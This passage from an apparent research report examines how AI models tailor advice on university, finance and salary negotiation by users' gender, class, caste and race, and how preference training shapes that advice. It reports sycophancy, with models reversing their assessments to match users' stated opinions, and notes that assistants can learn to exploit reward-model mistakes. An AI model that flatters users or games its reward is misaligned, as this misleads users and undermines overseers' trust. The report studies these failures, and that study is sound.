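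The models also differed widely. GPT-5.2 showed a statistically significant difference for only one of the 14 labels, working-class, and it was small. Grok 4.1 Fast separated the classes most sharply. DeepSeek Reasoner still rated labelled students 0.29 above the control when it had their grades, whereas more detail brought other models' ratings closer together. Across all the models, only 111 of 756 combinations of label, setting and level of detail differed significantly from the control. The formula therefore works fairly well for class and poorly for race, though this varies by model.

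In this experiment the models judged a student on a counsellor's behalf and could reply only with a letter. A student who asks for advice directly may get a longer answer that mentions several options, which could soften the difference or make it harder to notice.

### University recommendations by class

*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested advice given directly to students. The researchers invented 360 students from 40 countries, each of whom stated their gender, nationality and financial background and asked for three master's programmes "where I have a good chance of acceptance". The basic request did not mention grades. The researchers sent every request ten times to three small open models, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They scored the recommended universities by their place in the QS world rankings, from 1 for first place to 0 for any university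 outside the top 1,200.

| Stated financial background | Gemma | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Moderate | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Low | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

All three models recommended less prestigious universities to poorer students. Mistral's average score fell the most, by 41%. If every recommended university were ranked, that would mean a drop from about 45th place to about 515th. Part of the fall may come from Mistral suggesting more unranked universities, which score 0, to poorer students.

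Some of this may be sensible. A student who mentions a low income probably wants to hear about affordable courses, and a prestigious university abroad may be out of reach without funding, although Shailya and colleagues point out that many leading universities offer scholarships, so a low income need not rule them out. But the request was about the chance of admission. Without grades, the models could estimate academic ability only from the students' backgrounds. The scores would follow the same pattern whether the models made assumptions about ability or about money, so we cannot tell from them which assumption the models made.

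The models also mostly recommended universities in the places their training text covers best. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for between 52% and 80% of the recommendations, although the students came from all over the world.

Information about an individual did not always override what the models had learned about a group. When the researchers added that a student had an engineering background and a strong academic record, the models still suggested many social policy programmes to women and transgender students. This is less encouraging than the counselling results, but these models are much smaller and older, so the finding may be weak evidence about current assistants.

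### Financial advice in India

A model giving financial advice has even more to guess, because a savings plan depends on what a person already has. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) examined these guesses in 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Each request came from a fictional Indian whose profile could include gender, age, education, employment, caste and place of residence, but never any sums of money. GPT-4o had to estimate the person's wealth, monthly income and savings, give advice, and then estimate what those three figures would be after the person followed the advice.

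All the rupee figures in the results are therefore guesses generated by the model. The people are fictional, so nobody followed the advice, and the later figures cannot be checked against real outcomes. Mahajan added wealth, income and savings to get "total resources". This measure is crude because it adds monthly income to accumulated assets and may count savings twice.

GPT-4o assumed that men started with 60.1% more than women with otherwise identical profiles. The table gives the figures before and after the advice, in thousands of rupees, with percentages relative to the women's figure.

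| | Women | Men | Gap | Gap in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean before advice | 165.4 | 264.7 | 99.3 | 60.1% |
| Mean after advice | 263.6 | 386.9 | 123.3 | 46.8% |
| Median before advice | 25 | 27 | 2 | 8% |
| Median after advice | 100 | 120 | 20 | 20% |

The average gap between men and women widened in rupees but narrowed in percent. The model projected a gain of about 122,000 rupees for men and 98,000 for women, but the women's gain was larger relative to where they started. By the averages, whether the advice made inequality worse depends on the measure. The medians are clearer, because the gap between the middle man and the middle woman widened in both rupees and percent.

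The means and medians differ so much because GPT-4o assumed very large differences among old people. At 70, the average man started with about 362,000 rupees more than the average woman. At 18, 25 and 30, women started with slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Mahajan's audit does not show that naming a district narrows the gender gap, because the profiles that named one of India's 777 districts all described 25-year-olds. The gap was smaller in these profiles, at 2.5% before advice and 7.9% after. Mahajan concludes that the model relies more on gender when the profile does not say where someone lives, which would fit the statistical discrimination formula. But 25-year-olds had hardly any gap even without a district, as the men started with 3.6% less than the women and ended with 3.6% more. Most of the apparent narrowing therefore comes from comparing young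 people with a group that includes pensioners.

The district profiles are also more useful because men and women started with almost equal wealth, 23,600 and 23,000 rupees respectively. GPT-4o still predicted that men's monthly income would be 19.4% higher than women's after following its advice. The difference in starting wealth can hardly explain that gap. The model either gave men more lucrative advice or predicted that they would earn more from similar advice.

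Mahajan also compared estimates by caste, using India's official categories, which separate the General category from the groups that qualify for affirmative action (Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes). GPT-4o's estimates of total resources after advice were 72,600 rupees lower for Other Backward Classes than for otherwise similar people in the General category, 114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes and 113,100 lower for Scheduled Tribes. Most of each difference was already in the starting estimates. People who did not state their caste received almost the same estimates as the General category, so the model treated them by default as relatively privileged.

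The advice differed most clearly in how often it mentioned government schemes, which appeared in 34% of answers to people in the General category, 71% for Scheduled Castes and 74% for Scheduled Tribes. Some of this difference may be good tailoring, since India runs schemes specifically for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. Nearly everyone received some advice about saving or investing, whatever their caste. Riskier assets such as shares came up in 50% of answers for the General category and 44% for Scheduled Castes.

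In Mahajan's examples on gender, GPT-4o told men about mutual funds, property and professional networking, but told women with the same profile about fixed deposits, self-help groups and work they could do from home. It suggested training in coding or data analysis to one man, and in basic literacy and numeracy to the matching woman. It is hard to tell how typical these examples are. A keyword count found only modest differences between the topics covered for men and women. A second language model compared the paired answers and found bias in about 96% of them, and human reviewers nearly always agreed. But GPT-4o answered each profile only once, so the audit did not measure how much its answers to the same woman would vary.

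It also cannot show whether the model's assumptions exaggerate reality because, as Mahajan notes, no dataset gives the true wealth of people with exactly these profiles. Men in India hold more wealth than women on average, and GPT-4o's estimates for different states closely followed the states' actual output per person. The 60.1% could be a fair average or a large overestimate. Either way, a woman with substantial savings would receive a plan designed for someone without them.

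### Guesses that do not come from a group

Many of the guesses a model makes to fill gaps have no basis in what it has learned about a group, although the formula assumes they do. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people, usually a job and one or two hobbies. They then asked the models for things such as a birthday gift, a weekend itinerary and a description of the person's flat. Another model checked 143,616 claims about these people from the answers.

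On average, 26% of the claims repeated what the person had said, and about a third were reasonable inferences from it. Another 10.5% were based on stereotypes about a job or group, and 31% had no basis. Every model made unsupported claims at least 35% of the time. The models made them more often for people who fitted a stereotype (45%) than for people who defied one (37%).

Some of the tasks almost forced the models to invent details, since nobody can describe a stranger's flat from three facts. Choosing a gift, the most concrete task, is probably a better guide to ordinary advice, and there 27% of the claims were unsupported. Random inventions, unlike stereotypes, also don't create a gap between rich and poor users. If a model is as likely to imagine a mortgage for a rich user as for a poor one, its advice gets worse for both.

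An invented detail may last longer if the assistant stores it. In a trial over eight rounds of conversation, most of the models steadily added inferred traits to their notes about a user, and the five that added them fastest removed at most 5% of the earlier ones. The trial covered only two fictional users, and the models had instructions to keep what they had already recorded.

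## How training for user satisfaction can favour stereotyped advice

A model trained only to predict text learns which courses, jobs and savings plans usually go with which kinds of people. Preference training then turns the model into an assistant by rewarding answers that people rate highly. This can strengthen the learned associations if people give higher ratings to advice that matches what they expected to hear, or weaken them if raters mark down answers that look prejudiced.

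### From pairs of answers to a trained assistant

Developers first collect comparisons, in which a model writes two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, note that these raters are typically crowd workers, and that outsiders know little about who they are in most datasets.

People cannot rate every answer an assistant will ever write, so developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. It reads a request and an answer and produces a score, r. The difference between two scores gives the predicted chance that a person would pick answer A over answer B:

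P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A leads by 2 points, it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make a quantity called the pairwise loss as small as possible. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, give the standard version:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), averaged over all the comparisons

When the answer the person chose leads by 2 points, the loss is 0.13. When it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the scores towards the order the person chose. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so a high score means an answer beats the alternatives, not that it is good.

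People often disagree about which answer is better. The loss is then smallest when the predicted chance that someone chooses A equals the share of people who chose it. If 70% chose A, its score should be higher than the other answer's by log(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85 points.

In the last step, the assistant writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the assistant could otherwise learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. If this step worked perfectly, the result would be:

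odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^((r_A − r_B) ÷ β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model gave A and B equally often before training, and 70% of people prefer A. With β at 1, the trained assistant gives A 70% of the time. With β at 0.25, the odds rise to about 30 to 1, and it gives A 97% of the time. When a clear majority of raters prefer one answer, a weak penalty can therefore make the assistant give that answer almost every time. Some methods train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they are designed to produce the same result.

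### What the comparisons leave out

A rater judges advice within minutes of reading it, while the effects of a career choice take years to appear. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that momentary approval is therefore an incomplete goal for systems that people consult about their lives. Developers could follow up with users, but long-term results are scarce, slow to arrive and affected by many things besides the advice. Training relies on ratings because they are plentiful and easy to collect.

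The model also cannot learn from these comparisons to offer something that neither answer contained. If both answers to a question about retraining omit grants, the rater's choice between them provides no information about grants. A rater who knows about grants might be unhappy with both answers, but the loss reflects only which one the rater preferred.

Each comparison also concerns a single request, so none shows how the assistant treats different users. A reward model could score modest advice higher for poor students and ambitious advice higher for rich ones, even if every individual choice it was trained on looked reasonable. Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that developers who track each user's satisfaction can easily miss a pattern in which users the assistant challenges and which it simply affirms.

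These omissions matter more if people like to hear their own views repeated. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and preference training encourages it whenever raters reward agreement. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 people spent three to five minutes discussing a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money, with an OpenAI model. The researchers randomly assigned the model a side. Participants found the model more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion.

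People rewarded agreement, but not similarity in general. The researchers also made the model either extroverted or introverted, and introverted participants rated the introverted version as less trustworthy and competent. But a debate about space exploration is very different from advice about one's own career, where many people may be glad to hear they could aim higher.

### A modest answer that pleases

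In a worked example with invented figures, the woman who wanted to retrain as an accountant earns $32,000 a year, has 20 working years left and never expected to go to university. The AI could recommend either a bookkeeping certificate or an accounting degree that she could take in the evenings with the help of a grant.

| | Certificate | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to her | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Years of study, still earning $32,000 | 1 | 4 |
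| Salary afterwards | $38,000 | $52,000 |
| Earnings over 20 years, minus the cost | $752,000 | $952,000 |
| Share of people like her who prefer this answer | 70% | 30% |

The degree is riskier. Suppose 40% of people in her position drop out after two years, having spent $4,000, and stay on their old salary. They end up with $636,000. The average for everyone who starts the degree is $825,600, which is still $73,600 more than the certificate, assuming everyone completes the certificate. The degree pays better on average as long as her chance of finishing it is above about 37%.

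Most people like her still prefer the first answer, because it sounds achievable and confirms what they already had in mind. If the penalty is weak, as in the calculation above, the trained assistant recommends the certificate to such users 97% of the time. Suppose only 30% of users from wealthy families prefer the certificate. If the reward model can distinguish the two groups, the assistant recommends it to the wealthy group 3% of the time. Training thus turns a 40-percentage-point difference in preferences into a difference of more than 90 points in advice.

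In much real training, someone other than the user chooses between the answers. A crowd worker who reads that a user is behind with the rent may pick the certificate for her, believing it is the kinder suggestion. The assistant would then learn the rater's idea of what suits poor people, which may be further from the user's interests than her own preference. Whether the user or a rater chooses, the training does not take the $73,600 into account.

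### When people adjust their wishes to their prospects

The woman may sincerely prefer the certificate. An adaptive preference is one that a person has lowered or reshaped to fit limited opportunities. The philosopher Jon Elster developed the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster distinguished adaptive preferences from deliberately learning to want what one can have, since the fox does not notice that his taste has changed, or why.

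The economist Amartya Sen used such cases to argue against measuring people's well-being by their satisfaction. Someone who has been poor for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small things and stop wishing for more, and a measure of satisfaction would then understate what they lack. Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers complained of poor or indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although there was little reason to think the widows were healthier.

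The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described a similar case. Jayamma, who lived in the Indian state of Kerala, carried bricks at a kiln for years, earning less than the men and with no chance of promotion. She accepted this as the way things were and did not protest. If she had asked an AI assistant about her wages, she might have given a high rating to a reply that treated them as normal. Because of cases like hers, Sen and Nussbaum consider what people are able to do and be, which they call capabilities, as well as what people say they want.

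One objection is that overriding someone's stated wishes for their own good is paternalistic. The woman in the example knows how tired she is in the evenings and how badly losing $4,000 would affect her. A 40% chance of dropping out is a good reason to choose the certificate, even if the degree pays better on average. An assistant also can't tell from a few messages whether a modest wish is adaptive. If it assumed that poor people's modest wishes were adaptive and rich people's were genuine, it would be stereotyping in a different way.

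Anderson and colleagues try to meet this objection by letting the user decide. They propose a mode that users can switch on, in which the assistant may carry out requests, think a problem through with the user or challenge the user's plans. Unlike an AI agent that ignores a request for the cheapest option, the assistant would have to give reasons for any disagreement, and the user could always overrule it.

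Recommending the certificate but adding a sentence about the degree and the grant would be a smaller change, and it would deal with much of the problem. The user would still make her own choice, but she would know what she was turning down. Some people who had already considered a degree would find the extra sentence tiresome and might rate the answer lower. Preference training could then teach the assistant to omit the sentence, even though people who had never heard of the grant needed it most.

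### Older systems that optimised the wrong target

Preference training optimises for something easy to measure and harms some groups more than others. Before chatbots were common, researchers found the same problem in online advertising and health care.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, studied a field test of an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The advertiser wanted men and women to see it equally, but fewer women did. Advertisers compete for young women's attention, particularly those aged 25 to 34 according to a summary by the Lazaridis Institute, so it costs more to show them an advert. A system that simply looked for the cheapest views showed this one to more men, which required no assumption about who belongs in engineering.

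Predictions about who will click can have a similar effect. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts and gave competing adverts identical target audiences. When they asked Facebook to maximise clicks, the adverts reached different audiences. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, adverts for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female, and adverts for jobs with taxi companies reached one that was 75% Black. The audiences for housing adverts also differed by race. These results describe only the researchers' own adverts.

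Facebook might have shown the lumber adverts to more men because men had clicked on them. To check, Ali and colleagues made some stereotypically male and female images more than 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the adverts differently, which means that its software had classified the images and predicted who would be interested. The audience for the same advert also changed with its budget, from more than 55% male when the budget was very low to less than 45% male when it was high, as we would expect from Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation.

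Cost was a misleading target for a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to find patients with complex needs and offer them a programme of extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than white patients, who had 3.8.

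The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its developers treated cost as a proxy for need. But because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on white patients who were equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

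User ratings may be a proxy for benefit, as cost was a proxy for need in the hospital's algorithm. Helpful answers usually please people and sick patients usually cost more to treat, so each proxy looks accurate on average. The algorithm underestimated one group's needs because past disadvantage had lowered that group's costs. If past disadvantage has also lowered what some people hope for, their ratings will understate how much more ambitious advice could help them. The comparison is limited because the hospital's algorithm determined who got help, whereas a user can reject an assistant's advice.

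### Whose preferences the reward model learns

A reward model can also be less accurate for some users than for others. Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer. They used software to rewrite the requests and answers with features of African American English, and checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher. All 17 did so less often for the rewritten text, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

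A reward model compared two answers to the question "Can you help me interpret my blood test results?" In the standard English version, it gave the higher score to the answer that recommended seeing a professional. In the version with African American English features, it gave the higher score to the answer that offered to review the results. Training on such scores could teach an assistant to be less careful with some users. But the reward models also favoured replies in standard English when requests were in African American English, and some speakers may want such replies too. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot less trustworthy when it used the dialect.

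The rewriting may explain part of the fall in accuracy, since speakers of the dialect had rated the output of one of the tools as only moderately natural. The researchers also tested about 2,400 texts written by people, mostly tweets. The results were mixed, with slightly more reward models preferring African American English than standard English. These texts were a poor match for what reward models normally score because they had no requests attached, but the result still makes it less certain that reward models generally score the dialect lower.

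The accuracy gap is larger for people with unusual preferences. Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of comparisons in which some preferences were much rarer than others. With the standard loss, the model predicted common preferences correctly 88% of the time in one collection and 79% in the other, but rare preferences 57% and 31% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so in the second collection the model usually favoured the answer that users with rare preferences liked less.

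This happens because the loss averages over all comparisons equally, so common preferences have the most influence on the scores. Reward models that also received information about each user did not reliably do better, and the accuracy of one fell to 34% on rare preferences in the first collection. However, giving rare preferences more weight raised accuracy on them from 31% to 73% in the second collection, and lowered accuracy on common ones by about 2 percentage points.

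"Rare" here describes preferences, and the study did not test whether poor people, women or any other social group hold rare ones. But if most raters think a short course is the sensible choice for someone on a low income, a poor student who wants an ambitious plan has a rare preference and would be at a disadvantage, as would others who defy a stereotype.

### Before and after preference training

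A direct way to test how training on people's preferences changes a model's advice would be to run the same audit before and after the training. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for stereotypes about people, between GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, and GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback.

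The researchers measured stereotypes by asking the models openly about African Americans, and by showing the models tweets in African American English or standard English and asking what the writer was like, without mentioning race. They then scored the models' favoured adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Average score of the adjectives | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
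|---|---|---|
| When the question named African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| When only the dialect gave a clue | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Training made the open stereotypes much more positive but hardly changed the hidden ones. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that people recognise open racism and remove it during training, but that the usual training data contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. A developer who tested only for open stereotypes would wrongly conclude that training had solved the problem. Across the 12 models in the study, African American English was also associated with less prestigious jobs.

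The comparison is old, and GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 differ in more than their use of human feedback. It also measured judgements of a writer, which do not always carry over into advice, as Kantharuban and colleagues' results on dialect showed.

Experiments have shown that people reward agreement, that reward models serve some preferences badly, and that a model's hidden associations can survive preference training. The claim that preference training makes advice to poorer or lower-status users more modest is an inference from these results. Some evidence suggests the opposite effect. When van der Linden and colleagues found too many female software developers, and Adamczyk and colleagues found higher ratings for Black girls, both suspected that later training had overcorrected a stereotype. Preference training may well correct the prejudices that raters recognise while leaving or strengthening those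 that look like common sense.

### Losing useful options

Advice can be narrower when a model has more information about the user, and this narrowing has been easier to measure than to explain. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, built a test called PRISK and ran it on 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took some user profiles from real Reddit posts and invented others. Each profile covered ten traits, such as age, gender, education, economic status and health, and came with an invented conversation history.

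To measure narrowing, they combined 50 of these users with 100 open questions, such as how to earn some extra income. They pooled all the answers to a question into one list, usually of about 20 options, and had a language model mark which options would be useful to each user. Human reviewers agreed with its judgements about 84% of the time. The main measure was:

useful-item recall = useful options the model mentioned ÷ all options useful to that user

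The table gives the averages for all 13 models, along with the scores out of 5 that human raters gave the answers for usefulness.

| What the model received about the user | Useful-item recall | Usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.3% | 4.6 |
| Past conversations | 55.0% | 4.4 |
| Profile | 43.5% | 4.5 |
| Both | 39.6% | 4.3 |

When the models had both kinds of information, they left out more than half of the useful options, but the ratings fell by only 0.3 points. The raters may have preferred a short list, since good advice need not cover every possibility. They may instead have failed to notice the missing options, in which case training on their ratings would do little to restore them. The figures don't show which explanation is right. PRISK also compared the same models with and without user information, so it cannot show whether preference training caused the narrowing.

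If everyone lost options equally, advice would get worse without creating a gap between groups. PRISK therefore includes a second measure, the attribute exclusion rate. Among users who would find a given option useful, this is the percentage of those with a trait who don't receive it, minus the percentage of those without the trait who don't. For example, if an assistant failed to suggest consulting work to 60% of the women who would find the suggestion useful and 35% of the men who would, the rate for women would be 25 percentage points.

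Wang, Wu and colleagues report which groups missed which suggestions for only one question, about common kinds of side income. The models directed users aged 22 or under towards online surveys and small digital tasks, and women towards selling crafts and freelance photography, with fewer of the higher-level career options. Users in poor physical health were less likely to be told about better-paid work such as consulting, which many people can do from home. These patterns match familiar stereotypes, but they come from one question with 42 possible options, and at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would produce about two significant differences for each trait.

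PRISK's results on sycophancy help show when flattery could create a gap. The researchers gave users a strong opinion, such as a dislike of a school of philosophy, and asked the models to assess a thinker from that school. When they reversed the user's opinion, 94.8% of the answers reversed too. This tendency was general across user profiles. Of the questions that drew a sycophantic answer, 58% did so for at least three quarters of the profiles, and only 5.5% did so for just a small minority.

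Sycophancy of this kind depends more on what users say than on who they are, but it would still widen the gap between groups if their members expressed different expectations. A user who writes "I'm only looking for something small" might get a modest plan, and people who have had fewer opportunities may be more likely to write that.

### Users often prefer answers without their memories

The argument that training for user satisfaction encourages tailoring depends on users liking tailored answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with 87 people, using their own questions to ChatGPT and memories drawn from their chats and recent lives. Each participant compared pairs of answers from the same model (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5), one that used the memories and one that did not.

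When the models were told to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without it in 41.9%, with no preference in the rest. Telling the models to personalise as much as possible lowered the preference for answers with memory to 34.6%, compared with 49.3% for answers without it. Telling them to use memories only when this would clearly improve the answer raised the preference for answers with memory to 43.3%, slightly more than the 40.6% for answers without it.

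Preferences differed by model, which the averages don't show. Participants preferred Claude's answers with memory by 48% to 37%, and GPT's by 44% to 35%, but they preferred Gemini's answers without memory by 60% to 31%. The study selected pairs in which memory had made a large difference, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they chose the same side only 68% of the time.

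Automatic judges favoured answers with memory far more often than participants did. In the comparisons where participants had a clear preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2, as a judge, chose it 67% of the time, and a widely available reward model given the memories chose it 81% of the time. Training an assistant on these judges would push it towards more tailoring than its users wanted, so excessive tailoring could result from predicting user satisfaction poorly.

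The participants were also less likely to prefer an answer that assumed more about them than their question had established. This is the best evidence against the idea that people simply reward stereotypes about themselves, and it suggests that honest user feedback could reduce some unjustified tailoring. But participants saw the tailored answer next to one written without the stored memories about them. Someone using an assistant at home normally sees one answer and can object to an assumption only if it is visible in that answer.

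## How assumptions about what people want shape career and pay advice

When an AI assistant advises someone on a job negotiation, its assumption about what they are worth shows up in the salary it recommends, and its assumption about what they want in the terms it suggests they ask for. Researchers can measure both recommendations, so they have tested tailored advice most directly on pay.

Many people ask for such advice. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) counted nearly 3 million messages about pay each day from American users in January and February. About a quarter were requests for arithmetic, such as turning an hourly wage into a yearly salary, so fewer sought negotiation advice. In a survey of 2,131 American adults reported by HR Dive, one in three had asked AI about their salary, a raise, a bonus or how to negotiate. The Harris Poll ran that survey with Ruth AI, an AI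 career service that has an interest in the subject.

AI pay estimates could do a lot of good for people with few professional contacts, who find it hard to learn what a job pays. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4's estimates closely matched national pay figures for American occupations. But a negotiator also needs to know how far above the usual figure to aim, and there is no official statistic for that.

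### Lower salary targets for women

Born and colleagues ran two studies. To make the requests in the first study realistic, they based them on how experienced professionals had used an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two American universities. The invented candidates were marketing managers, IT managers or management consultants, aged 35 or 45, who stated whether they were a man or a woman. The requests deliberately gave little other information, which left what to consider up to the model. Wilson (2026) says in *AI negotiation advice steers women toward caregiving benefits* that the model was a version of GPT.

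Across 6,000 answers, the model recommended $2,408 more for men on average (95% confidence interval: $2,097 to $2,720). Men received the higher figure in all six combinations of job and age.

The second study was a stricter test, and the researchers registered their predictions in advance. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. This time only a first name and matching pronouns indicated gender. All the names were stereotypically white, to keep race from affecting the comparison. Every model recommended higher salaries for men, with gaps ranging from $1,594 for Llama to $15,915 for Claude.

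The effect sizes ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 in Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the typical spread of the answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen recommendation for a man is higher than one for a woman 54% of the time, and a d of 0.56 means 65%. Even with the larger effect, a woman who compared her answer with a male colleague's would find hers higher about a third of the time.

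The gap averaged $5,820 across the four models. Born and colleagues advise against relying on this figure because it depends on how much weight each model gets. Every model answered the same number of queries, so the figure should be close to a simple average, in which case leaving out Claude would reduce it to about $2,500. The gap's consistent direction is better evidence than its size.

The models also suggested wider salary ranges for men than for women, by $919 to $6,892. The gap was largest for Claude, whose ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women. Born and colleagues interpret this as giving men more room to negotiate, but men's higher target salaries may explain part of the gap, because a range often widens as the salary at its centre rises.

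Hardly anyone wants less money for the same job, so differences in what men and women want cannot easily explain the lower salary targets for women. The models may have learned that women tend to earn less, or that employers react badly when women ask for more. The audit cannot identify the cause, which could be the training data, preference training or the way the models generate answers.

### Different things to ask for

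In the first study, Born and colleagues extracted every term of a job offer that the model suggested negotiating. Standard items such as health insurance and pensions came up about equally often for men and women, but less common ones did not. Women received 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of those of parental leave. Men received 89% of the mentions of working with clients, 64% of those of severance pay and 61% of those of shares or share options.

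These percentages are shares of the answers that gave a particular piece of advice. Of the answers that suggested asking for childcare support, 80% went to women, which does not mean that 80% of women were given that advice. The figure would be the same if only ten answers had mentioned it, eight of them to women.

The second study avoids this problem because the models had to rank the same 25 terms for every candidate. The table shows the largest differences as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the models ranked the term higher for women, and a ratio below 1 means they ranked it higher for men.

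| Higher for women | Odds ratio | Higher for men | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | Shares or share options | 0.61 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | Help with relocation | 0.63 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | Severance pay | 0.73 |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | Technology and equipment | 0.75 |
| | | Salary increases | 0.75 |

If a term had a 50% chance of reaching the top half of a man's list, an odds ratio of 2.32 would mean a 70% chance for a woman, and a ratio of 0.61 would mean a 38% chance. The models ranked 10 terms significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference.

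Born and colleagues then checked whether the pattern matched traditional gender roles. They asked 500 American adults to rate each term from −10 (strongly associated with a breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a caregiver), and compared the ratings with how much more important the models had made each term for men than for women. The correlation was −0.71 (confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45), meaning that the more people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to favour it for men relative to women. All four models showed this relationship, which suggests a shared stereotype rather than a quirk of one system.

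The stereotype could also harm men. Wilson cites Forbes contributor Kim Elsesser's point that the same advice steers men away from caregiving. A new father who would gladly take six months' leave is less likely to hear that he could ask for it.

Another possibility is that the models are predicting real preferences. Women may on average care more about flexibility, and men more about pay. Born and colleagues reply that advising individuals on that basis would still be statistical discrimination, even if the averages are correct. They also cite research suggesting that men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms become more alike when people can clearly see what those terms cost in long-term pay. If so, a model that learns preferences from past behaviour learns some of them from people who lacked that information.

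Born and colleagues think their audit results fit a model that gives the advice it predicts a typical man or woman would approve of, but they say the audit's design cannot establish this.

### Why a list of priorities is harder to check than a salary

A woman who receives a suspiciously low salary target can check it by looking up what others earn or reading job adverts, and the law increasingly helps her. Since January 2026, Ontario has required employers with 25 or more staff to state the expected pay in public job adverts. Wilson cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that 71% of the province's adverts did so by June.

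A list of negotiating priorities is much harder to check than a salary figure, because employers often settle terms such as flexible hours, relocation and severance case by case and rarely publish them. The terms also have no common unit. A researcher can subtract one salary from another, but cannot easily say whether a list headed by remote work is better or worse than one headed by shares, since that depends on the person and on what the shares turn out to be worth.

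Even a small change in the order of a list of things to negotiate can matter, because someone who can press for only two or three will probably choose from the top. Shares can build wealth and working with clients can lead to promotion, while flexible hours may make it possible to keep the job at all. A check that compared only salary targets would miss these differences. An employer comparing its signed contracts could not tell whether a woman had turned down shares or never thought of asking for them.

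### Migration, caste and the wording of the question

Researchers have tested gender more than any other trait, but some audits of pay advice have included others. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which invented users applied for junior and senior jobs in Denver in five fields, including law, medicine and engineering. Each user stated one trait, such as being a woman, Hispanic or a refugee, and asked what salary to request. The researchers put every version to four models 30 times.

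Of 400 comparisons between users who differed in one trait, 111 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. The models often suggested lower pay for women than for men. They also tended to suggest higher pay for expatriates and mostly lower pay for refugees. Both words describe people who have moved to another country, but "expatriate" suggests a well-paid professional, so this comparison is close to a test of social class.

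The researchers next combined the traits with the highest and lowest average figures. The models recommended significantly higher pay for a "male Asian expatriate" than for a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. Because the researchers deliberately chose the extremes, the result shows how large the differences can become when disadvantages add up, but it is weak evidence about a typical user. The requests also gave no education or experience, so the models may have based their recommendations on quite different careers with the same job title.

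Sorokovikova and colleagues argue that memory makes such combinations of traits realistic. Few people would list their gender, ethnicity and migration history when asking about pay, but an assistant could collect these facts over months of conversations. This is plausible when users state the facts themselves. When models had to infer traits from a single ordinary conversation, Neplenbroek and colleagues found an average gap in salary advice of only $360.

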